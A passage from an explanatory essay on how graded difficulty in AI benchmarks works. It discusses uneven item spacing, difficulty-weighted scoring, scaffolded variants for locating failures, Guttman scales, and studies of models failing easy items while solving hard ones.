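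This makes it a sensible default, which is all Sun and colleagues claim. A company that wants a model for routine customer requests has good reason to weight easy items more heavily. An evaluator who only needs to know whether a model has reached a certain level may want most items near that level. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, calls such a test "peaked". It is precise for test-takers near the peak and much less precise for others.

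"Uniform" also depends on the scale, since items spaced evenly by failure rate are not evenly spaced in IRT difficulty.

There is some evidence that the default helps. Sun and colleagues removed items from eight math benchmarks so that the remaining ones covered the scale more evenly. They compared each benchmark's ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while removing items at random raised it only to 0.895. More than half of the rise to 0.930 came from one benchmark, Minerva-Math, so the typical benchmark gained little.

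### Gaps between items

A benchmark can also have stretches of the scale with no items at all. Let $G$ be the width of the largest such gap. Suppose that training improves a model, but only within a range of difficulties of width $w$. An evaluator runs each item $k$ times before and after training and uses a statistical test that raises a false alarm with probability $\alpha$, say 5%. Let $\Pi^*$ be the chance that the best possible test detects the improvement in the worst case. Sun and colleagues show that

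$$\Pi^* = \alpha \ \text{ for every } k \text{ if } w \le G, \qquad \Pi^* \to 1 \ \text{ as } k \to \infty \text{ if } w > G$$

If the range of difficulty where the model improved is no wider than the largest gap in difficulty between items, it may lie entirely inside that gap. In that case, the model does as well as before on every item, so repeated runs provide no evidence of the improvement. Even the best statistical test does no better than declaring an improvement at random 5% of the time. A range wider than the largest gap must contain at least one item, and enough runs of that item will reveal the change.

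This is a worst case, since an equally narrow improvement elsewhere on the scale might cover dozens of items. But the guarantee for wider ranges is also weaker than it may look, because it relies on checking each item separately, and most people only look at the average. If a model's success rate rises by 50 percentage points on one of 500 items, its average rises by 0.1 points.

### How uneven benchmarks are

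Sun and colleagues measured both problems in 25 benchmarks from seven domains: math, coding, agentic tasks, logic, science, instruction-following and medicine. They estimated difficulty with a one-parameter IRT model, adding a guessing floor for multiple-choice questions. They used answers from 12 models with 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters for 21 of the benchmarks, and results from a public leaderboard for the four agentic ones. They rescaled difficulty within each benchmark so that the easiest item had a difficulty of 0 and the hardest had a difficulty of 1.

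Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from uniform, which means that the average item would have to move by a tenth of the scale or more. Eight had a gap of at least 0.10. A few examples show that the two problems often occur in different places:

| Benchmark | Items | Distance from uniform | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA (science questions) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 |
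| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 |
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 |
| AIME 2026 (competition math) | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 |

The gaps in the AIME sets are roughly what one would expect from so few questions. Thirty items placed at random between the two ends of the scale would leave a largest gap of about 0.14 on average. Sample size doesn't explain the gaps in HumanEval as well, because 164 random items would leave a largest gap of only about 0.035. Sun and colleagues rightly argue that a gap hides improvements whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause, and a small benchmark mainly needs more items.

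The rescaling complicates comparisons between benchmarks because a tenth of the scale may be a small step in one and a large step in another. A single extremely hard item also stretches the scale, which opens a gap below that item and squeezes the others towards the easy end. The estimates of the largest gap are also uncertain, with standard deviations from 0.017 to 0.041, so the count of eight could easily be off by one or two.

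To fill gaps in difficulty, Sun and colleagues built BenchFill, a program that has a language model rewrite existing items. The target is the middle of a gap, and the program starts from the items closest to it in difficulty. The language model writes several variants of each item, and another model checks their answers. The program then runs the original 12 models on the variants to estimate their difficulty, and uses the variants closest to the target as starting points for the next round. In one example, the target was 0.885. The original problem, about six black rooks on an 8 × 8 chessboard, had a difficulty of 0.864, and a version with seven black rooks on a 9 × 9 board had a difficulty of 0.886. People reviewed the final items.

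BenchFill added three new items to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 33%, close to the 35% that perfectly placed items would achieve. Rewriting random items with the same budget reduced the width by 18%.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether filling a gap reveals improvements. They trained three models to improve near a gap in one of the AIME sets and compared their scores before and after training. They detected none of the improvements with the original 30 questions, but all three after adding one BenchFill item. The averages imply that success on the added item rose by about 72, 84 and 100 percentage points, so it accounted for nearly all of the measured gain. An item in the right place can therefore reveal an improvement, but the result then depends on one question, which a model could have learned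 to answer without getting better at others of similar difficulty.

### More credit for harder items

Instead of changing the items, an evaluator can change how much each one counts. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EIP*, present a method, also called RankLLM, that gives more credit for harder items. (ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, likewise gives later levels more weight.) It calculates a difficulty $\pi_q$ for each question and a competency $\pi_m$ for each model together:

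$$\pi_m \propto \sum_{q \text{ solved by } m} \frac{\pi_q}{S(q)}, \qquad \pi_q \propto \sum_{m \text{ that failed } q} \frac{\pi_m}{F(m)}$$

Here $S(q)$ is the number of models that solved the question and $F(m)$ is the number of questions the model failed. Each question divides its difficulty equally among the models that solved it, and each model divides its competency equally among the questions it failed. The program repeats this until the values converge, adding a small equal share for every model and question each time. A model therefore gets more credit for solving a question that few others solved. If 3 models solve one question and 27 solve another, each solver of the first gets nine times as much credit as each solver of the second, even before the difference in difficulty is counted.

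Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 30 models from 2024 and 35,550 questions. It ranked Qwen2-0.5B, which got 20.2% of the questions right, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which is about thirty times its size and got 30.5% right. They attribute this to the hard questions, of which the smaller model solved 5.5% and the larger one only 2.4%.

That ranking makes sense only if the smaller model's successes on hard questions came from skill, and there is reason to doubt that they did. Several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so even a model that guesses will get some questions right that strong models get wrong, and the formula doesn't correct for guessing. An item with a wrong answer key will also look very hard, because strong models "fail" it, while a weak model may pick the listed answer by chance. Weighting by difficulty gives extra credit for both kinds of lucky answer.

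The method also assumes that success on a hard item matters more to the evaluator than success on an easy one. An evaluator checking whether a model is reliable on simple requests may care most about failures on easy items. Zhang and colleagues tested their ranking on invented models, two of which had solved 85 of 100 questions. The method ranked the model with five hard successes above the one with four. A one-parameter IRT model tied them, as it does whenever two models answer the same items and get the same number right. But Zhang and colleagues had defined the model with five hard successes as the better one, so the test shows that the method rewards hard successes but doesn't establish that they should count for more.

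The evidence for the order of difficulty is better. That order matched the majority view of 20 people on 90% of 70 pairs of questions. Counting how many models failed each question agreed with the majority on 63%, and one-parameter IRT on 50%. The 50% is odd, because one-parameter IRT should order the questions almost exactly as counting failures does. The fitting or the treatment of ties may explain the difference. But agreement about which of two questions is harder doesn't show how much more the harder one should count.

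### Where a model starts to fail

No weighting can make up for difficulties that the benchmark doesn't test. In the invented suite of one-, three- and eight-step word problems, a model that passes the three-step level and fails the eight-step level might first fail anywhere from four to eight steps. Adding a hundred more three-step and eight-step problems would make both scores more precise but wouldn't narrow this range. Adding a set of six-step problems would cut it roughly in half. On AIME 2024, the largest gap in difficulty between problems covers 18% of the scale. A model that solved every problem below that gap and none above it could have its limit anywhere in the gap.

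The eight-step problems also introduced discounts and shared costs, so the gap doesn't show whether the added steps or the new content caused the failure. EngTrace's Advanced label had a similar ambiguity.

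## Using simpler versions of a task to locate a failure

If a model fails an eight-step problem involving discounts, simpler versions can help show whether the cause was the discounts, the length of the solution or a one-off slip. An evaluator can test each skill separately, change one source of complexity at a time, or give the model some of the steps already solved.

### Testing the parts and then the whole

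*We-Math* (Qiao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tests models on school math problems that come with a picture. Experts broke problems that combine two or three concepts into one-step problems, one per concept. The test set has 525 of these composite problems and 1,215 one-step problems. A model answers all of them, and each composite problem then falls into one of four outcomes. The last two columns show the counts for GPT-4o, the best model in the study.

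| Outcome | One-step problems | Composite problem | Strict count | Loose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | at least one wrong | wrong | 164 | 164 |
| Poor generalization | all right | wrong | 80 | 80 |
| Mastery | all right | right | 185 | 278 |
| Rote memorization | at least one wrong | right | 96 | 3 |

Rote memorization is unusual because the model solves a harder item but fails an easier one that the harder one seems to require (a *hard-to-easy reversal*). But most of these cases disappear under the loose rule, which still credits a model with mastery if it solves a two-concept problem and only one of its two parts. GPT-4o's count falls from 96 to 3. Under the strict rule, a single slip on an easy question is enough for a case to be labeled rote memorization. A lucky guess on the composite problem is also enough, since all the questions are multiple-choice.

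Qiao and colleagues assume that a model solves a composite problem by solving each part and then combining the results:

$$P(\text{whole}) = P(\text{part}_1) \times \dots \times P(\text{part}_k) \times P_{\text{reason}}$$

A model can solve a composite problem without having solved all its parts separately. GPT-4o solved 281 composite problems but all the parts of only 265, so it must sometimes have guessed, used another method, or made a mistake on a part it could do. The parts still matter, since GPT-4o solved 70% of the composite problems whose parts it had all solved and 37% of the others.

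The label "poor generalization" also needs some care. Each one-step problem includes the answers to the earlier ones, and the last one asks the original question. A model that gets this label can therefore do every step when given the earlier results, but fails when it has to produce them all itself. Random slips can cause this too. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with no special difficulty in combining steps, will solve all three parts but fail the whole on about 20% of three-step problems.

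The best evidence for the labels comes from an experiment in which Qiao and colleagues gave the models short cards explaining the relevant concepts. The cards substantially reduced the failures labeled missing knowledge and hardly changed those labeled poor generalization, as one would expect if the labels are roughly right. But "missing knowledge" is too narrow a name, because GPT-4o's second most common type of error was misreading the picture.

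Researchers still use these outcomes. *MIRL* (2026), a paper on training models that handle images and text, describes them as a way to reveal problems in a model's reasoning.

*Hierarchical Deconstruction of LLM Reasoning* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to open questions that need a written explanation. Its dataset, DepthQA, has three levels. The deepest has 91 human-written questions that ask for analysis, such as why a neural network trains faster with one type of activation function (the formula each unit of the network applies to its input) than with another. GPT-4 Turbo broke these into 359 questions about how to apply knowledge, and those into 1,121 questions about facts and concepts, such as what an activation function is.

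GPT-4 Turbo also scored the answers from 1 to 5. To measure failures on deeper questions, Ko and colleagues compared the score on a question, $s$, with the average score on the simpler questions directly below it, $\bar{s}$:

$$\text{forward discrepancy} = \max\left(0, \frac{\bar{s} - s}{4}\right)$$

If a model averages 4.5 on the simpler questions and scores 3 on the deeper one, the discrepancy is 0.375. Cases where the simpler answers were poor don't count, because then there is nothing to explain.

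Seven of the eight models, all from 2024 or earlier, had their lowest average score at the deepest level. Llama 3 70B, the best model, dropped only slightly, from 4.76 on facts to 4.65 on analysis. For Llama 3 8B, about 41% of the questions showed some forward discrepancy, averaging 0.9 points on the five-point scale. Supplying the simpler questions and their answers improved the smaller models' answers to the deepest questions but did little for the largest models. Perhaps the smaller models lacked some of the facts or didn't use them, while the larger models already had the facts and used them.

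A breakdown of this kind has to be complete. Otherwise, a model could do well on all the simpler questions and still fail the deep one because it lacks a fact that nobody tested. People who checked about a quarter of DepthQA judged that 83.5% of the links between questions covered everything necessary.

### Changing one source of complexity at a time

To find out which feature of a problem makes it hard, an evaluator needs problems that differ in only one respect, not just the problem's separate parts. Such problems are difficult to find among existing questions. For *OpenExempt*, Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates them.

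The problems are about American bankruptcy law. People who file for bankruptcy can protect some of their property from creditors, for example up to $4,450 of a car's value. Each state has its own list of exemptions, and which list applies depends on where the person lived in the 730 days before filing. OpenExempt has five tasks that follow the order of a lawyer's work:

1. Find out which jurisdictions' exemptions the person may use.
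2. Match each asset to the exemptions that cover it.
3. Calculate how much of the asset's value each exemption protects.
4. Find the smallest total value that must remain unprotected.
5. Write out the complete plan that achieves the best result.

The program picks the facts, writes them up using templates that a legal professional has checked, and calculates the correct answer. Three of the nine test suites are graded levels (basic, intermediate and advanced), in which several kinds of complexity increase together. The other six are diagnostic, and most vary a single factor, such as the number of assets or previous residences.

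Servantez and colleagues ran 13 models on these suites. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall both when a model leaves out correct items and when it adds wrong ones. On the first task, GPT-5's score fell as the person's residence history grew longer:

| Number of residences | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's score | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

All six reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) had their largest drop between three and four residences. The number of assets had much less effect on GPT-5. Going from two assets to eight lowered GPT-5's score on the complete plan by only 0.034, compared with 0.348 for Llama-4-Scout, a smaller model. So if both models fail a case with eight assets and four residences, the number of assets is a plausible cause for Llama-4-Scout but an unlikely one for GPT-5.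 A single graded suite could not have separated the effect of assets from that of residences.

GPT-5's score on the complete plan falls from 0.93 in the basic suite to 0.40 in the advanced one, which has more assets, more residences, more states and some misleading statements. Servantez and colleagues attribute such drops to the interaction of several difficulties. Their results for the number of assets don't establish this, because the separate effects of the other changes might add up. Detecting an interaction requires varying two factors separately and together, then checking whether the combination lowers the score by more than the sum of their separate effects.

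One experiment added the same irrelevant facts and unfounded opinions to all five tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 0.76 to 0.79 when it only had to find the smallest unprotected total, but fell from 0.82 to 0.58 when it had to write out the complete plan. Because the added statements were identical, they seem to have lowered the score only in combination with the harder task. The strongest reasoning models showed a similar pattern.

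### Handing over solved steps

The remaining approach is to give the model a *scaffolded variant* of the problem it failed, which is a version that already contains the answers to some of the intermediate steps. Teachers call this kind of temporary support scaffolding.

*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) automates this. In one of its examples, a word problem from GSM8K, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The task is to work out how much she earns per day.

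A strong "teacher" model, GPT-OSS-120B, splits the problem into three steps: Janet uses 3 + 4 = 7 eggs, she has 16 − 7 = 9 left to sell, and she earns 9 × $2 = $18. The teacher then rewrites the problem with the first step solved, and again with the first two solved. It doesn't write a version with all three solved, since that would give away the answer. A problem with $K$ steps therefore has $K - 1$ scaffolded variants.

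Next, the teacher attempts all the variants, and the problem stays in the test only if it solves every one. This removes most problems in which the teacher made a mistake in an intermediate step. Finally, the model under test attempts the original problem and, if it fails, the variants. In the published example, it fails twice before it succeeds:

| Version | Steps left for the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
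| Original problem | add, subtract, multiply | wrong |
| States that Janet uses 7 eggs | subtract, multiply | wrong |
| States that 9 eggs are left to sell | multiply | right |

The *minimum scaffolding level*, $k$, is the smallest number of solved steps that leads to a correct answer. Here $k = 2$, so An and colleagues infer that the model can multiply, but can't subtract when it also has to multiply afterwards. They treat the solved steps as the bottleneck. If the model fails every variant, they call the problem intractable for that model.

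The teacher also assigns each step to a broader skill, such as keeping a running total. This lets An and colleagues compare results across problems by counting how often each skill, or combination of skills, was the bottleneck.

The six models tested came from the Qwen, Granite and Llama families and had 2 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The problems came from GSM8K, from Math-Hard, which contains difficult competition problems, and from ToT Arithmetic, which contains calculations with dates and times. Without help, the models solved 78% to 94% of the GSM8K problems, 25% to 46% of Math-Hard and 18% to 46% of ToT Arithmetic. Scaffolding raised the scores on all three, especially on the two harder sets. On Math-Hard, the most frequent bottleneck was turning the words of the problem into algebra.

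Models with similar total scores can have different weaknesses. Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-8B each solved about 32% of ToT Arithmetic. On 61 problems with the same sequence of unit conversions and sums of durations, Qwen solved 46% without help and Granite only 21%. On 65 problems about finding a time when two people could meet, Qwen failed 23% even when given the solutions to every step but the last, while Granite failed 8%.

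### What a rescued answer shows

An and colleagues tested whether the solved steps made the problems easier or whether the rewording alone did. For three models, they took the ToT Arithmetic problems that each model had solved only with scaffolding (515 to 616 per model) and replaced the supplied answers with placeholders such as "[VALUE]". Accuracy fell from 100% to about 12% on average.

This drop is less decisive than it looks. The 100% results from including only problems that the model had already solved with scaffolding. The placeholders may also have made some problems impossible. When the teacher rewrites the egg problem to say that Janet uses 7 eggs, it can leave out the three she eats and the four she bakes with. If a placeholder then replaces the 7, the problem can't be solved. The control does make it unlikely that the models were just responding to a familiar phrase in the new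 wording, but it doesn't show how many of the failed problems they would have solved with the original numbers in different words.

An and colleagues count a problem as solved with scaffolding if the model succeeds on any of its variants, which supply some of the steps already solved. A five-step problem therefore gives the model four more attempts. If rewording alone gave it a 10% chance of success each time, four attempts would turn about 34% of its failures into successes. A fairer comparison would give the model four rewordings of the original problem with no steps solved. It would also help to check whether a model that succeeds with two solved steps still succeeds with three, because if it fails, the first success was probably luck.

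Solving steps for the model also leaves fewer steps in which it can make an error. Suppose a model does each of the three steps in the egg problem correctly 90% of the time, and its errors are random. It fails the original problem 27% of the time, because $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.27$. When the first step is solved for it, it succeeds 81% of the time. So in about four out of five failures, someone using the method would identify addition as the bottleneck, although addition is no harder for this model than subtraction or multiplication.

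Any method that always solves the steps from the beginning has this bias towards early steps. An and colleagues conclude that failures come from early breakdowns in coordinating several skills, but random slips would produce much the same pattern. The models' slips are probably less random than in the example, since a model that misreads a date once may well misread it again in the next variant. Random slips also can't explain why Qwen did better on one kind of problem and Granite on another. If every step carried the same risk for a given model, the model that slips less often would do better on both. The results are therefore better evidence of which kinds of problem a model finds hard than of the exact step at which it goes wrong. Running each variant many times, with some randomness in the model's answers, would show whether one step fails much more often than the others.

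The diagnosis also depends on how the teacher divides the problem. An and colleagues divide the egg problem in two ways. Their main example has three steps, but elsewhere they list five, of which the first three are counting Janet's eggs, subtracting three, and subtracting four. A model that needs two solved steps under one division may need three or four under the other. A solver could also use a different method, such as calculating that all 16 eggs are worth $32 and subtracting $14 for the seven that Janet uses. A hint about the number of eggs left over doesn't complete any step of that solution.

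An and colleagues tested how much the division matters by repeating the analysis of ToT Arithmetic with Claude Opus 4.6 as the teacher. On average, 3.7 of each model's five most frequent bottlenecks were the same as before. This reasonable agreement suggests that the main bottlenecks aren't just a quirk of one teacher. But both teachers solve the steps from the beginning, so they share the bias towards early steps.

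The filter removed 42% of the Math-Hard problems, and Granite-3.3-8B's accuracy was 46% on the rest, compared with 37% on the full set. The method therefore covers the hardest problems least well, which is where a diagnosis would be most useful.

Testing each step separately to confirm a diagnosis can also mislead. The six models scored only 11% to 29% on the steps that An and colleagues classed as extracting quantities from a text. Yet they solved most of the GSM8K problems, which they could hardly do without finding the numbers in the text. More likely, these steps make poor questions by themselves. For example, one step is "Determine the total number of eggs produced each day," which is an odd question when the problem already states that number.

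OpenExempt can directly test whether supplying solved steps helps, because its program can insert the correct answer to any earlier task. The next table shows the scores on the fourth task, which is to find the smallest unprotected total.

| Correct answer supplied | GPT-5 | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Which jurisdictions apply | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Which exemptions cover each asset | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
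| How much each exemption protects | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The first kind of help worked very well, which confirms that these models often choose the wrong jurisdiction when the person has lived in several states. But the other two kinds, which complete more of the work, made scores worse than no help. Servantez and colleagues suspect that reasoning models learn in training to solve problems from start to finish, so a half-finished solution disrupts them. Whatever the cause, a model that fails a scaffolded variant may have the skills for the remaining steps but struggle with the form of the help. Some of the problems that An and colleagues class as intractable could be failures of this kind, although their small models may not react as GPT-5 does.

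### Levels drawn from the failures themselves

For an AI agent, which carries out a task by using software tools over many steps, dividing the work in advance is harder because there are many ways to do it. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, looked at the failures and derived a set of levels from them. They gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. The best model in their December 2025 test, GPT-5.2, completed 61%. They describe five levels of capability:

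| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1. Tool use | A model enters "gold", a loyalty tier, as a customer's ID number. |
| 2. Planning | A model searches for orders by product name when it first needs to look up the product's ID. |
| 3. Adaptability | A search for "Vortex Labs" finds nothing because the database spells it "VortexLabs", and the model reports that the shop doesn't carry the brand. |
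| 4. Groundedness | A model searches for orders from 2024 although its instructions give the current year as 2025. |
| 5. Common sense | A customer wants a refund for a package that has arrived, and the model doesn't recognise this as a return. |

According to Ritchie and colleagues, weaker models fail mostly at the first two levels and the strongest mostly at the last two. They defined these levels after seeing the results, by reading the failed attempts, sorting them into categories and arranging the categories in order, so the pattern does not come from a graded suite. They don't report how many failures fell into each category, and leave the counting to future work.

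The hierarchy is therefore a hypothesis that fits these failures, but the same failures can't confirm it. Some of the order may come from the way agents work. A model that can't operate the search tool never gets far enough to misinterpret the customer's message, so its common sense goes untested. Some cases could also belong to more than one level. Trying "VortexLabs" without the space takes adaptability and arguably common sense. To test the order, one could write the definitions down first, have people classify new failures without knowing which model produced them, and then count the failures at each level.

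The examples are still useful to a developer, who would try to fix a misused search field differently from a misread message. Ritchie and colleagues present the hierarchy as a diagnostic aid and point out that even the best models sometimes make basic mistakes with tools.

### Does grading improve the diagnosis?

None of these studies began with a model that had a known fault, so none shows how often its diagnosis was right. None compared a graded suite with an ungraded one on the same fault, either. The case for grading rests mostly on the logic of the designs, plus a few experiments in which researchers changed the suspected cause and the score changed with it. Weston and colleagues' memory network, which solved the three-sentence stories once it could make more than two lookups, is probably the clearest example. The concept cards in We-Math are a weaker example, and so is the large improvement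 in OpenExempt when the models were given the applicable jurisdictions.

Benchmarks that aren't ordered by complexity can also reveal where a model is weak. *TIDE* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary benchmark and a table of several models' scores on each question. A language model that isn't given those scores proposes ways to group the questions, such as by topic, type of ability or complexity. The program keeps the grouping that best combines consistent results for each model within a group with large differences between models. It then divides each group again in the same way.

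Chen and colleagues built these groups from 1,500 questions per benchmark and checked them on 1,500 others. Across five models and four benchmarks, the weak groups ranked in a similar order on the new questions, with rank correlations between 0.70 and 1.00. Each model's accuracy on its weak groups was 1 to 38 percentage points below its average. The correlations may have been computed from very short lists, because exactly 0.80 appears five times among the 20 results, which is typical of rankings with only four or five entries.

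The groups can also be small. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on questions about microeconomic markets and GPT-5.4 scored 83.3%, although their overall scores differed by one point. But a model scores 83.3% if it misses one question out of six, or three out of eighteen. And a program that searches many groups for large differences will find some by chance.

Finding the same weakness on new questions does not explain it. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 41 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.2, on calculations with large numbers in DROP, a reading test. To find out why, an evaluator would probably write simpler versions of those questions, with smaller numbers or with the relevant figures picked out of the text.

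Researchers could compare the two approaches directly by training a fault into a model, such as consistent errors when borrowing in subtraction, and giving the model to evaluators who don't know what the fault is. Half the evaluators would use a graded suite and half an ungraded one with the same number of questions, and the researchers would count how many in each group found the fault. They should also include some models without a planted fault, since a method that leads evaluators to report a fault in every model would otherwise look successful.

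## When models solve hard items and fail easier ones

A graded suite is easiest to interpret when a model passes every item up to some difficulty and fails every item above it. This pattern is called a *Guttman scale*, after Louis Guttman, the social scientist who described it in the 1940s. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (2015) gives the example of a mathematical ability scale that runs from counting to division. Anyone who can divide should also be able to do everything lower on the scale.

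On a perfect Guttman scale, the total score shows which items the test-taker solved. Five items allow 32 patterns of right and wrong answers, but only six fit the scale, one for each score from 0 to 5. A test-taker who scores 3 must have solved the three easiest items. Whenever a model solves a harder item but fails an easier one, as in the "rote memorization" cases in We-Math, its answers don't fit the scale.

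The *coefficient of reproducibility* measures how closely a table of answers fits the scale:

$$\text{CR} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of errors}}{\text{number of answers}}$$

An error is an answer that differs from what the model's total score predicts. The table shows hypothetical answers from five models to five word problems (1 is right, 0 is wrong).

| Model | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 8 steps | Score | Errors |
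|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Model C has a score of 3, so it should have solved the first three problems. It failed the two-step problem and solved the five-step one, which makes two errors. Model E also has two, so the coefficient is 1 − 4/25 = 0.84. (Some versions count only the fewest answers that would have to change to make each row fit. That is one each for C and E, which gives 0.92.)

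The scale's 0.84 is only slightly better than what you would get by ignoring the scores and guessing the most common result for each problem. That method predicts 19 of the 25 results correctly, or 0.76, and the scale predicts only two more. The eight-step problem, for instance, is easy to predict without any scale because nobody solved it.

Language models' answers vary from run to run, so we shouldn't expect them to fit a Guttman scale perfectly. *Zipbench* (2026) reports repeated runs of 20 models on four benchmarks. Each model's success rate was high on easy items, dropped near a threshold that depended on the model, and stayed low on hard items. This pattern is a Guttman scale with noise, and IRT predicts how much. In the Rasch model, a test-taker with ability 1 will fail an item of difficulty −1 and solve one of difficulty 1 in about 6% of attempts at the pair. If the easier item has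 a difficulty of 0.5, the figure is 19%. Some reversals are therefore normal even when the order is right and every success comes from skill, especially between items of similar difficulty.

### ConsisEval

To study reversals directly, an evaluator needs pairs of items where one is certainly harder than the other. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ConsisEval, a benchmark of 732 such pairs. The easy items came from existing benchmarks: 298 three-step problems from GSM8K, 164 programming tasks and 270 instructions with a single constraint, such as writing a riddle without commas. GPT-4 then wrote harder versions of each item, and human annotators chose the best one and corrected it.

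The steps or knowledge needed for the easy item had to be a proper subset of those needed for the hard one. In one pair, the easy problem is to count the bedrooms in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version is to count the windows, given that each bedroom has two.

The *consistency score* is the chance that a model solves the easy item of a pair, given that it has solved the hard one. Yang and colleagues ran each question several times to estimate the model's chance of success, $P(a_i)$ for the easy item of pair $i$ and $P(b_i)$ for the hard one. The score is

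$$\text{CS} = \frac{\sum_i P(a_i)\,P(b_i)}{\sum_i P(b_i)}$$

The score is an average of the model's success rates on the easy items, with more weight given to pairs whose hard item the model usually solves. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score of the 19 models, averaging 92.2% over the three domains. Claude 3 Opus averaged 91.8%.

It is tempting to read 92.2% as a measure of how well success on hard items guarantees success on easy ones. But suppose a model solves 92% of all the easy items, whatever happens on the hard ones. Its consistency score would also be 92%, and knowing that it had solved the hard item would add no information. The formula can be rearranged to show this:

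$$\text{CS} = \bar{P}(a) + \frac{\text{Cov}(P(a), P(b))}{\bar{P}(b)}$$

The first term is the model's ordinary accuracy on the easy items. The second is positive only if the model does better on the easy items whose hard partners it can also solve. That second term is the interesting part, and for the strongest models it was small:

| Model and domain | Accuracy on easy items | Consistency score | Gain (points) |
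|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, instructions | 84.2% | 91.8% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, code | 85.5% | 88.1% | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, math | 96.2% | 96.8% | 0.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, math | 96.5% | 96.6% | 0.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, code | 34.5% | 74.7% | 40.2 |

Strong models have less room to gain, so it helps to ask what share of the failures disappears. For GPT-4 Turbo, knowing that it solved the hard item removes about half of the expected failures on instructions, but less than a fifth on code and math. A model that lacks a skill needed for the easy item should fail the hard one too, which would produce a large gain, as it does for Llama 2. The small gains suggest that GPT-4's failures on easy code and math items mostly had other causes. (In math there were few failures to explain. Claude's 3.5% amounts to about ten problems, so a handful of answers could change the picture.)

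Because of this problem, Yang and colleagues also report a relative score, which places the consistency score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the model's accuracy on easy items, and the ceiling is the score of a hypothetical model whose chance of success drops by the same amount from the easy to the hard item in every pair. On code, GPT-4 Turbo's score is 35% of the way from floor to ceiling, and Llama 2 70B's is 82%. The ceiling is approximate, because adding the same amount to every hard item's success rate can put an easy item's rate above 100%. Still, the relative score measures how orderly a model's failures are better than the consistency score does, and on code it reverses the ranking of these two models.

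### Is there a level with no errors?

ConsisEval compares items in pairs. A user may care more about whether there is some level of difficulty below which a model can be trusted completely. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, looked for such a level in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. (Lexin Zhou also led the later work on ADeLe.)

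The researchers used five benchmarks: additions, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions, and tasks such as reformatting a schedule. Each had its own measure of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum. They used a survey to convert these measures to a common scale from 0 to 100, where a score is the percentage of people expected to fail the item. Each item appeared in 15 wordings.

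The models made more errors on items with higher human difficulty, but they also made errors at the easiest levels. No LLaMA model reached 60% on the easiest items of any benchmark, with science scores corrected for guessing. GPT-4 improved over GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear improvement on easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

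Zhou and colleagues use "less reliable" in their title to mean that users can't predict where the errors will be. The larger and more heavily trained models still got more answers right. The newer models also declined to answer much less often and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

Some of the easy items weren't very easy, though. Naming the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto has a difficulty of 92, even though Toronto is one of the world's better-known cities. A model that fails that benchmark's easier questions may therefore not be failing at something most people can do. This is less of a problem for anagrams, where a three-letter example has a difficulty of 18.

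Nobody appears to have repeated either study on the models of 2025 and 2026. Zhou and colleagues excluded models that reason at length or use tools, and warn that these may behave differently. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later published dozens of examples of similar failures by four newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They call these examples anecdotal, and the examples can't be used to estimate how often the models fail.

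*The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) provides a little evidence on a more recent model. It tests models on 200 Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. (*Advocaat* is a lawyer, a drink similar to eggnog, and the surname of a football coach.) Three people attempted each puzzle. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.3% of the 57 puzzles that all three people solved, and 72.5% of the 43 that none of them did. It therefore still failed some of the puzzles people found easiest, but fewer than three of the 57. These results don't justify assuming either that current models make no errors below some level of difficulty or that they fail easy items as often as GPT-4 did.

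### Random variation

A reversal can have at least six causes, and some undermine a graded suite much more than others. Random variation is the easiest to check, because the evaluator only has to run both items again.

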